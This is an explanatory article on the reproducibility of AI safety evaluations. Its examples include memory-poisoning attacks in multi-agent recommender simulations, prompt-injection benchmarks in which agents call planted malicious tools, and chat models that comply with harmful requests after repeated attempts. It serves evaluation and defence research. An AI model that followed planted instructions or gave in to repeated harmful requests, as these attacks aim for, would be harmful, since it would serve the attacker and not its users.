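# Reproducibility of safety evaluations for LLM-based recommender and agent systems: seeds, judges, metrics and system settings

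## What is being measured, and what counts as reproducing it?

A recommender system picks the films, products or articles that a website shows each visitor. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which infers one person's taste from what other people chose: if two customers have bought the same ten records, an eleventh that one of them bought is a fair guess for the other. In newer designs a large language model does some of this work, and a few designs use many agents, each a language model that acts over several steps and keeps a memory between them. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of using such agents for recommendation. A developer can show items to agents with different traits and count their preferences, or can make every user and every item an agent and let preferences spread as the agents interact.

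The second design carries a risk because agents read what other agents have written, so someone who controls a few of them may be able to influence the rest. Researchers test for this by planting attackers in a simulated system, running it, and reporting an attack success rate (ASR), the share of counted cases in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred. The ASR depends on many choices and random draws, and a second team needs to know them to check it.

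### The AgentCF loop

Most of the direct safety evidence rests on the system from *AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Each user agent has a short text describing its current tastes and an archive of earlier versions. The text starts from a bland line such as "I enjoy listening to CDs very much". Each item agent has a single description, which starts from the item's title and category. The language model's weights never change, so everything the system learns is stored in these texts.

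At each step the program pairs an item that a real user bought with one the user did not buy. The user agent reads its memory and both descriptions, picks an item and explains why. The program then compares the pick with the purchase record. If the pick is wrong, the program prompts the model to work out what was misleading and revise the memories, for up to two rounds per step. The item's description comes to include some information about the user's taste, which the next user agent to encounter the item will read. User preferences therefore spread through item descriptions, as a form of collaborative filtering in text, and an attack takes the same path.

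Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, used AgentCF for safety tests. In the form they treat as standard, an orchestrator (the program that schedules the turns) selects a user and two films. The user agent ranks the films, both item agents rewrite their descriptions, and the user agent updates its memory. In an optional step, user agents swap summaries of their tastes.

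This differs slightly from the system that Zhang and colleagues described. They left the memory of the rejected item unchanged because they found that the model tended to criticize that item too harshly and forget that other users might like it. (The prompt in their appendix does ask for new descriptions of both items, so presumably the program discards one.) A successor system, *AgentCF++* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), updates both memories. The data differ too. Hu and colleagues call MovieLens-100K, a public set of film ratings, the canonical benchmark of AgentCF, but Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on Amazon reviews of CDs and office products.

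None of this makes either study wrong. It may hardly matter for recommendation quality, but it plausibly matters for a safety test, because an attacker-controlled user agent that meets two items in a turn can write into two descriptions under one rule and only one under the other. Reporting "We tested AgentCF" therefore does not fully specify what was tested.

### From set-up to percentage

Hu and colleagues sort attacks by the direction in which information flows. In dissemination, the attacker tries to plant unwanted content in other agents' memories. In extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information, such as personal details in a user agent's memory or the system's own instructions. Some attacks do both. The discussion below follows a dissemination test. Extraction tests often count leaked fields instead of agents, so a 40% result in an extraction test is not comparable to 40% in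 a dissemination test.

Hu and colleagues start with 100 users from MovieLens and build catalogues of 50, 100 or 200 films by resampling. They choose these sizes, but a random draw determines which users and films enter the simulation. Programs make such draws with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same code with the same seed makes the same sequence of draws. An experiment may well have several seeds, say one for sampling users and another for pairing films, and fixing one does not fix the others.

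In the main experiments, attackers make up a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents. Experimenters choose that fraction and whether an attacker takes over an agent's instructions or tampers with its stored text. They also choose, or draw at random, which agents become hostile. This selection may affect the results, since a film that many user agents meet can pass on more than a film that few of them meet. One of the attacks deliberately targets well-connected films.

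Once the turns start, each run involves many draws, including which user acts and which rival film is compared with the real choice. Zhang and colleagues made more popular films more likely to be drawn as the rival, and listed the rival first. They did this to make the choice hard, because language models lean towards popular items and early positions. A team that draws rivals with equal probability, or shuffles the order, is running a different experiment even if it uses the same name.

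Text generation adds more randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its temperature controls how randomly it picks the next token, and at 0 it picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and still ran every test case three times and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues averaged over five runs. Both studies measured recommendation quality, not safety. Hu and colleagues give neither a seed nor a temperature in their paper, though they link to a repository with their run scripts. They list statistical significance across repeated seeds as future work. In a system of this kind, a small early difference can affect later turns because each memory feeds into the next turn.

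Evaluators also have to decide when to stop. Hu and colleagues plot 200 turns for one attack and 50 for another, which is reasonable if the curves have flattened by then. If a curve is still rising, the reported rate depends mostly on when the team measured it.

At every turn, a language model judge, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5, examines the benign agents. The agents themselves run on Qwen3-235B-A22B. The judge receives an agent's current and original memory and the list of concepts the attackers planted, and returns a label of contaminated or clean. The experimenters choose the judge's model version and the wording of its instructions, and at any temperature above 0 its verdict is also partly random. Because Hu and colleagues know which concepts were planted, a plain text search could detect some of the contamination. They rely mainly on the judge and spot-check it with exact and similarity-based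 matching.

The ASR is then the share of benign agents that the judge labels contaminated, calculated separately for users and items at each turn. Suppose 25 of 100 user agents are attackers and the judge labels 30 of the other 75 contaminated. The ASR is 30/75, or 40%. If a second team also counted the attackers, which are contaminated by construction, it would get 55/100, or 55%, from the same run.

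The gap depends on both the share of attackers and the rate among benign agents, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. If attackers make up a share α of the agents and the rate among benign agents is *a*, the inclusive figure is α + (1 − α)*a*. When a quarter of the agents are hostile, that figure is 25% before the attack has spread. When half are hostile, an inclusive figure of 55% corresponds to a benign rate of 10%. Hu and colleagues vary the attacker share from 10% to 75% in one set of runs. At the 75% share, the inclusive figure could not fall below 75%, however well the benign agents resisted. Leaving the attackers out, as they do, is the sounder choice for measuring how far the attack spread.

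The measurement is also coarse. With 75 user agents, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. For items, the effect depends on the size of the catalogue. Leaving out a quarter of 50 films, rounded from 12.5, leaves 37 or 38 verdicts, and changing one moves the rate by about 2.7 points. With 200 films, 150 verdicts remain, and changing one moves the rate by 0.7 points.

The result is one percentage per turn, which is too many numbers for a table. Hu and colleagues therefore reduce each curve to the slope of its early, transient phase and the average of its later, steady phase. They also have to choose where the first phase ends and the second begins.

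### Three ways of getting the same result

Suppose the 40% is in print and someone wants to check it. Hu and colleagues presented their study at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, and ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* has short definitions of what checking can mean:

- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
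- Reproducibility: an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artifacts, meaning their code, data and scripts.
- Replicability: an independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed entirely on its own.

In the example, repeatability means that the original team runs its scripts again and gets a result near 40%. Reproducibility means that another team downloads those scripts, runs them with the same models, and also gets a result near 40%. This is harder when a company owns the models. Zhang and colleagues built AgentCF on two hosted OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613, so nobody can strictly rerun their experiments unless OpenAI still serves those versions. To test replicability, the other team writes a new simulator, perhaps with other films and another judge. Nobody should expect this to give exactly 40%, but a conclusion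 can still hold, for instance that contamination grows quickly and then levels off.

Until May 2020, ACM defined "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped them to match other fields, so "replicated" in a computing paper from 2018 may well mean what "reproduced" means now. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reports that some disciplines use the two terms interchangeably and that others give them directly opposite meanings.

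The committee's definitions are similar to ACM's current ones, but not identical. The committee calls a result reproducible if the same data, code and conditions of analysis give consistent results, and replicable if studies that each obtained their own data agree on the same scientific question. The original laboratory can carry out such a replication, whereas ACM requires another team. If someone runs the published AgentCF attack code on a fresh sample of 100 users, this looks like reproduction by ACM's wording because the artifacts are the original ones, but it is arguably replication by the committee's because the data are new. It is therefore better for a safety report to list what stayed fixed and what changed than to rely on either word.

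Hu and colleagues describe their work as reproducing attacks from general multi-agent systems, but they moved those attacks into a recommender and rebuilt parts of them to fit. Under the committee's scheme, this is closer to a test of whether earlier findings generalise, meaning that results are consistent in a different context or population. This is worth testing, but it shows little about whether repeating the earlier experiments would give the same numbers.

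None of these definitions requires identical figures. In the first version of its badge rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and adds that any differences should not change the paper's main claims. For an ASR, someone has to specify that tolerance. A second run that gives 44% instead of 40% differs by three verdicts out of 75. That difference matters little if the paper claims that the attack spreads widely, but it contradicts a claim that a defence keeps the rate under 42%.

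### Validity

A result can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. Validity, meaning whether the number measures what the claim is about, is a separate matter. The National Academies committee illustrates a related point about precision and accuracy with an archery target, where three arrows clustered tightly near the edge are precise but inaccurate. It adds that one can judge accuracy only against a known standard of truth. Without such a standard, closer agreement among results may simply reflect a more consistent bias.

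User agents in AgentCF record dislikes as well as likes, and Hu and colleagues count an agent as contaminated if its memory contains the planted material. A text search would therefore mark a benign user agent as contaminated even if the agent had recorded that it strongly dislikes the planted genre. Any team using the same search would get this result on every run and every machine. The result is correct if the claim is that planted text persists in memory, but wrong if the claim is that the attack made users like the genre, and rerunning the evaluation would not reveal the error.

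A language-model judge may or may not interpret the sentence correctly and label the agent clean. To find out, a team needs labels from outside the pipeline, for example from people who read a sample of the memories and apply a written definition of contamination. Hu and colleagues leave full calibration against human labels, including the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, to future work.

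## How much does a result change when only the random draws change?

If a team runs the same attack test twice and gets 40% and then 47%, whether the difference is a problem depends on how much the random draws alone usually move the figure. Hu and colleagues left repeated seeds to future work, so their results do not show how large this variation is for attacks on AgentCF. Better evidence exists for chat models and for single agents that use tools, where individual verdicts change quite often but the average over many test cases is steadier. Averaging may help less in a simulation where contamination spreads between agents, because the verdicts depend on one another.

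### The draws in one simulation

An AgentCF-style attack test can involve at least six kinds of random draw:

- Sampling of users and items.
- Placement of attackers.
- Order of interactions, including the choice of rival films.
- Token sampling by the agents.
- Training of a learned defence. If the defence includes a trained detector, its starting weights and the order of its training examples are usually random.
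- The judge's own token sampling.

One reported seed rarely fixes all of these random draws. A program may sample users with one library and train a detector with another, and each library has its own random number generator. The model server that produces the agents' text has another. The judge may run on a different company's server, which may not accept a seed.

Some variation comes from sources that have no seed to report. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits, retries and timeouts among the causes of variation in agent tests. These could matter more than expected in a recommender, because if the simulator sends requests in parallel and saves memories as the answers arrive, network delays can determine which version of a film's description the next user agent reads.

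### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

On a shared server, output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, which removes token sampling and leaves no draw to seed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, begins its explanation with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but cancelling the two large numbers first leaves 0.1.

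A language model computes the score of each possible token from many such sums. To use its processors efficiently, a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and it may split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the order of additions, which can change the last digits of the scores. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

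Thinking Machines argues that a language model can give different results for the same input mainly because the input is processed in different batches, and users do not control what else is in the batch. A server that processes exactly the same batch again gets exactly the same numbers, so the company considers the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, mostly irrelevant for language models. Its remedy is to write the routines so that they add in the same order at every batch size.

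*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change responses significantly. The effect is largest in models that write out long reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran security tests on seven agents with downloadable models, using a deterministic server. Reruns gave identical verdicts as long as every setting stayed the same. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, switching to a different running copy of the server for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 116 of 397 verdicts (29%). A second team that downloads the same model and uses the same seed could plausibly see differences of that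 size.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

The most direct measurement of seeds in a safety test comes from Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*. It concerns chat models that answer one harmful request at a time, with no tools, memory or other agents. Larsen used 876 requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, which are public collections for testing whether models refuse. (The current version of the paper, dated 15 October 2026, names these sources. The first version named a different collection, BeaverTails.)

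The four models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

Larsen summarises the labels with a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of responses that carry the most common label. For one request for copyrighted text, the 20 responses were 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 cases of compliance, so its SSI was 11/20, or 0.55. An SSI of 1 means every response got the same label. Larsen calls a request unstable if its SSI is below 0.8.

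The flip rate is stricter because it counts a request if its label differs on even one of the five seeds. The table gives the percentage of such requests at each temperature, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
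| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The SSI within one temperature, averaged over the models, fell only from 0.977 to 0.942 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Most requests were stable, and many of the unstable ones had only one or two stray labels. Instability was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with fewer copyright requests would presumably have given lower flip rates.

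Flip rates also rise with the number of runs, even when the model's behavior stays the same. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance that the runs will not all agree is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 88% for 20. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses, the models' flip rates were 18.4% to 27.7%, but these figures mix temperatures as well as seeds and are not comparable with the table.

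Part of the flipping comes from the judge, which ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0 even when the tested model ran at 0. With Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, 81 requests flipped across seeds. In at least 9 of them, all five responses were exactly the same, so only the judge can have varied. The judge may have contributed to other flips, but Larsen could isolate its effect only where all five responses matched.

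For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, a single label matched the majority of the five seeds less often as temperature rose: 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three seeds, agreement at temperature 1.0 was 94.8%. When Larsen drew one response from all 20, that response matched the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases.

These figures slightly overstate how reliable a single sample is, because that sample is one of the responses used to determine the majority. If a model complies exactly half the time and never gives a partial answer, a sample agrees with the majority of a set of five that includes it 69% of the time, but with the majority of five fresh responses only 50% of the time.

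The majority result may also be the wrong measure for a security test, because an attacker can repeat a request that the model usually refuses, and it may eventually succeed. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Among those, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators of agents report the worst case and the frequency of serious failures alongside the average.

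### Reruns of agents

Agents act over many steps, so an early difference has more time to affect the result. The best safety evidence on this comes from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking or travel booking, and an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. They replayed each episode exactly until the agent reached the planted instruction, then let it continue several times independently.

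When three of the tested model families acted without first writing out their reasoning, agreement between two continuations on whether the attack succeeded was 90% to 99%. With reasoning switched on, agreement fell to between 65% and 94%, so in the worst setting 35% of verdicts changed on a rerun. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since two continuations from Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 77% of cases without it and 81% with it. Every continuation starts at the planted instruction, so these figures exclude variation in earlier steps.

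The overall ASR was much steadier, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, because verdicts that changed from failure to success partly cancelled those that changed the other way. This variation matters little for a claim such as "the attack works about 40% of the time", but it matters much more for a small difference. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the ASR by 4.6 points on average, but 14% of single-run comparisons showed an increase.

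Bounite and Iklassov also reran two commercial models on Agent Security Bench, whose cases offer an agent a malicious tool alongside its normal ones. An identical rerun through the provider's service changed 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. But on 35 AgentDojo cases, a rerun changed no verdicts for either model. A model's rerun figure on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its figure on another.

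Capability tests, which measure whether an agent can do a task rather than whether it is safe, also help here because some of them avoid language-model judges. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software-repair agents ten times on each of 500 problems and scored them with automated tests. Within each of the twelve configurations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With the same noise per case, a 75-case test would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

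Setting the temperature to 0 did not make these agents more consistent, although it clearly did so for Larsen's chat models. The difference is probably due to output length, since Larsen capped each answer at 512 tokens, whereas the repair agents worked through many steps and often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. Temperature 0 can also change the behaviour a test is meant to measure. One of the repair agents solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. An evaluator who sets it to 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing a system that nobody would deploy.

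By contrast, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found little variation on short capability tasks, in which a model has to produce the right tool calls in one response. When 150 cases were run ten times at temperature 0 on three hosted models, only 0.7% to 2.7% of cases ever changed. The paper concludes that extra reruns add little precision for these tasks, which seems right for tasks this short.

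They also report that rewording the prompt produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. That ratio looks inflated, because it compares differences in single cases with differences in whole-run averages. In one comparison of two wordings, the average score did not change, and the reported standard deviation of 5.2 points would result from only 2 of 750 paired verdicts changing.

A recommender simulation probably behaves more like the long tasks because, even if each call to the model is short, its effects stay in memory and influence later turns. This is an inference from how AgentCF works, and repeated runs of an actual attack test would be much better evidence.

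### More runs or more cases?

Rerunning a test reduces one kind of uncertainty and leaves another untouched. Some cases are simply harder to attack than others, and which cases a test happens to contain affects its average. Call the variance of the cases' underlying success rates B (between cases) and the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same case W (within cases). With n independent cases and K runs of each, the variance of the mean is

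B/n + W/(nK)

Adding runs per case shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both. Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula and an example with 400 runs in total, where B is five times W. Using 100 cases with 4 runs each gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an average) 68% lower than using 10 cases with 40 runs each.

The balance between B and W varies widely between tests. It is usually summarized by the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), which is 1 if each case gets the same verdict on every run and 0 if all cases have the same chance of success. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated this correlation for search agents on two capability benchmarks, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that need reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, it ranged from about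 0.50 to 0.71. A language model scored the answers, so W includes some judge noise.

A low correlation can arise because the cases differ little from one another, so it does not by itself show that an agent is erratic. The 0.304 comes from the hardest GAIA questions, of which the agent answered only 6.6% correctly, and such a low success rate leaves little room for the cases to differ. The paper's advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the correlation rises also seems too strong, because with enough runs, a gain in the average can be real even if the agent remains just as erratic.

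Jia and colleagues computed the equivalent quantity for safety, though they call it by a different name. For the model Qwen3-8B it was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Their banking tasks show what this means in practice. With reasoning on, the test had 117 cases, an ASR of 38% and a correlation of 0.66. The total variance of a verdict is 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236, of which roughly 0.156 is B and 0.080 is W. If the cases are independent, the standard errors are as follows:

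| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 117 cases, 1 run each | 117 | 4.5 |
| 117 cases, 4 runs each | 468 | 3.9 |
| 117 cases, unlimited runs | unlimited | 3.6 |
| 234 cases, 1 run each | 234 | 3.2 |

Doubling the number of cases reduces the standard error more than any number of reruns would. Treating all 468 runs as independent observations is a common mistake that hides this, because it would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.9. Mustahsan and colleagues also print the formula for independent runs, shortly before the correct one.

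All this assumes that the claim is about attacks of this kind in general. If someone only wants to know whether a second team will get the same ASR on the same 117 cases, B no longer contributes to the error, because the cases do not change. The remaining error is about 2.6 points with one run per case and 1.3 with four, so reruns are the right way to reduce it. A report should state whether its error bars describe a rerun of the same cases or a new set of cases, since the two can differ a good deal.

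### Agents in one simulation are not independent cases

The 75 benign user agents in Hu and colleagues' simulation read one another's traces, so their outcomes are not independent. If an attacker happens to contaminate a popular film early on, many agents encounter it and their verdicts change together, whereas all of them may escape if the film comes up late. The formula above would give a standard error of 5.7 points for an ASR of 40%, but it treats the agents as 75 independent cases.

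The standard correction comes from survey statistics, where pupils in the same school, say, resemble one another. Suppose each verdict has variance v and any two verdicts have correlation r. The sum of n verdicts has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, which equals that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent verdicts. This is the effective sample size. With 75 agents and a correlation of 0.2, it is 75/15.8, or about 5. Extra agents hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is also 5. The next table shows how quickly the information disappears as the correlation rises, again for an ASR of 40%.

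| Assumed correlation r | Effective number of agents | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 22.5 |

These correlations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from AgentCF. One run is not enough to estimate the real correlation, because anything that shifts all the agents together looks the same as a higher or lower average. The real correlation might even be negative. If contamination always levels off at about the same share and only the victims change, the ASR will vary less between runs than it would with 75 independent verdicts.

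Treating the whole run as the unit avoids this problem and requires no assumption about r. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a security study of multi-agent web systems, takes this approach by defining a trial as one end-to-end execution of the system against one attack scenario. For a recommender, each run contributes one ASR, and the standard error of the mean ASR is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs.

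Averaging over later turns of the same run cannot replace new runs. Hu and colleagues average the ASR over the steady phase, which smooths out small fluctuations, but the agents' memories carry over from turn to turn, so the turns aren't independent. If an unlucky placement of attackers raises the ASR throughout a run, averaging over more turns won't correct for it.

The formula for cases and runs still applies, but a "case" is now a sample of users and films with its attackers in place, and K is the number of times the team reruns that set-up. Ten reruns on one sample of 100 users show how much the later draws matter, but not whether another 100 users would give a different result. For a fixed number of runs, drawing a new sample each time gives the most precise average. Rerunning a few of the samples is still worth doing, because it shows how much of the variation comes from the sample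 and how much from everything after it.

### Paired seeds and the number of runs

Most safety claims are comparisons, for example that a defence lowers the ASR by five points. If the defended and undefended systems run with different users and attackers, those differences add noise to the comparison. Paired seeds remove some of this noise. The team runs both systems with the same users, films, attackers and interaction schedule, then calculates the difference within each pair. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two systems' variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps whenever a set-up that is bad for one system is also bad for the other.

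Bounite and Iklassov used this design for single agents. They gave the defended and undefended agents the same keys, numbers that set the order in which an agent sees its tools. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR 1.6 points higher under six of the keys than under six others. If the defended agent had used one group of keys and the undefended agent the other, the defence's measured effect would have included that gap.

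They then tested a weak defence under eight new matched keys, using a design fixed in advance. The ASR fell under every key, by 4.8 points on average. Two earlier single-seed comparisons had shown drops of 4.5 and 1.8 points. Separately, they added an artificial three-point effect to this agent's results. A standard test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time, while averaging over six keys per arm detected it every time.

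Using the same seed in both arms does not guarantee that the runs are properly paired. If the defence makes one extra random draw, every later draw from that generator shifts, and the two systems then follow different schedules. It is safer to draw the users, attackers and interaction order beforehand and give both systems the same saved file. Token sampling is harder to match, because once the defence changes a prompt, the two systems are writing different texts and a shared seed no longer keeps their sampling matched.

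To choose the number of pairs, a team needs to decide on the smallest difference that would matter, and run a pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend a calculation of this kind, known as power analysis. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of pairs is

7.85 × (standard deviation / smallest difference)²

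Suppose the pilot gives a standard deviation of 6 points and the team wants to detect a 5-point reduction. The formula gives 11.3, so the team needs 12 pairs, or 24 runs. Adding a couple more pairs would be sensible because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. Detecting a 2.5-point reduction takes 46 pairs. Without pairing, if each system's ASR has a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 23 runs of each system, or 46 in all.

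Pilot estimates are also noisy. With five pairs and roughly normal differences, the true standard deviation could reasonably be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, the calculated number of pairs could be eight times too low. With ten pairs, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The team should fix the number of pairs before the main runs. If it keeps adding runs until the result is significant, it will find effects that are not there.

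A paired comparison also needs a minimum number of pairs to reach significance. The simplest test uses the probability that every pair would point in the same direction by chance. With five pairs the two-sided probability is 2/32, or 6%, so even a perfectly consistent result misses the 5% level. With six pairs it is 2/64, or 3%. For small effects on Agent Security Bench, Bounite and Iklassov suggest at least eight keys in each arm.

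These numbers serve a different purpose from Larsen's recommended minimum of three samples per request, which is meant to give each request a reliable label. Jia and colleagues found that getting the more likely label with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs per task for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on three of AgentDojo's four task groups, and 17 for another model. A team that only needs the average can often use fewer runs per case if it has enough independent cases.

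The obvious objection to repeated runs of a recommender is the number of judge calls they need. With 75 benign users and 75 benign films, a judge that reads every memory at each of 200 turns makes 30,000 calls per run, and 24 runs would take 720,000. Many of these calls are avoidable. The judge could read every turn while contamination is growing and every tenth turn once it has levelled off, which would leave more calls for additional runs.

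## Can a repeatable result still depend on arbitrary settings?

Repeating a run doesn't reveal the effect of a setting that stays the same each time. For example, if a program always lists an agent's tools in the same order, that order can decide the result without showing up in the error bars. Bounite and Iklassov studied settings of this kind on Agent Security Bench. In one case, an agent playing a psychological counsellor has two ordinary tools and a third, DiagnosisManipulation, added by the attacker. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on this case twice on the same deterministic server, with the same task, tools and planted instruction. The attack failed once and succeeded once. The runs differed only in the hash seed of the Python program that ran the benchmark, which moved the attacker's tool from the end of the list to the start.

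They call such details content-free state, meaning settings that are not part of the claim and give no information about the system under test. For example, hash seeds are not part of a claim that 36% of these attacks succeed against Llama-3.1-8B. Whether a setting is content-free depends on the claim, however. If a company ships an agent with a fixed tool order and makes a claim about that product, the order is part of what it has to test.

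### How a hash seed changes a verdict

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, wrote 400 attacker tools, 40 for each of ten scenarios such as finance or medicine. A planted instruction urges the agent to call one of them. If the agent does so, the simulated tool returns a fixed sentence, and the scorer records a successful attack when that sentence appears in the transcript. The hash seed affects this verdict in four steps:

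1. The benchmark puts the names of the agent's tools into a Python set, together with the name of the attacker's tool. A set is a collection with no defined order.
2. The model has to read the tools in some order, so the benchmark turns the set into a list. The order depends on each name's hash, a number that Python computes from the text.
3. Python picks a new seed for these hashes each time it starts, to protect programs from inputs that attackers choose to slow them down. To get the same hashes again, someone has to set the seed by hand, and the benchmark does not.
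4. The agent reads the list, and some models are more likely to call a tool that comes early.

Reruns gave identical verdicts only when they used the same seed. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, although its ASR stayed within a range of 5 points. The table also shows the ASR under two fixed orders, with the tool names sorted forwards and backwards.

| Agent | Verdicts changed between two seeds (average %) | ASR range across seeds (points) | ASR, reverse-sorted (%) | ASR, sorted (%) |
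|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1 | 2.5 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5 | 1.8 | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Most of the changes in individual verdicts cancel out, so they don't show up in the ASR. Gemma-3-27B had the same ASR, 8.2%, with two different seeds, even though 7% of the verdicts differed. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they reworded prompts on a tool-calling test. One model's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the spread they report implies that up to about 4% of paired verdicts differed.

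There is strong evidence that the seed affects the verdict by changing the tool order. Bounite and Iklassov compared the same case under two seeds 20,770 times. In 5,439 of these comparisons, both seeds happened to produce the same order, and the verdict never differed. All 1,313 changed verdicts came from the other 15,331 comparisons.

### Why sorting the list does not solve it

Sorting the tools by name is the obvious way to make every run use the same order, but it also fixes the position of the attacker's tool. In the benchmark, attacker tools have capitalized names, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while ordinary tools have lower-case names with underscores. Standard computer sorting puts capital letters before lower-case ones, so the attacker's tool always comes first, or last if the sort is reversed.

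For Llama-3.1-8B, sorting the list instead of reverse-sorting it raised the number of successful attacks from 118 to 193 out of 400. Most of the changes were in the same direction, with 84 attacks succeeding only with the sorted list and 9 only with the reverse-sorted one. The results with either order would pass any test of repeatability, but the choice of order also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B look equally vulnerable with the reverse-sorted list, but more than 12 points apart with the sorted one.

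Other work confirms that position can matter this much. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, when offered two tools with identical descriptions, chose the first-listed tool more often by 72 percentage points. But when the description praised a tool that could not do the job, one of these models strongly favoured the second position. To account for position effects, *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between interchangeable tools, runs each query five times and rotates the list each time.

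The right figure to report depends on who controls the order of the tools. If nobody does, an average over random orders makes sense, which is 38.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears, the relevant figure is 48.2%, from the worst position.

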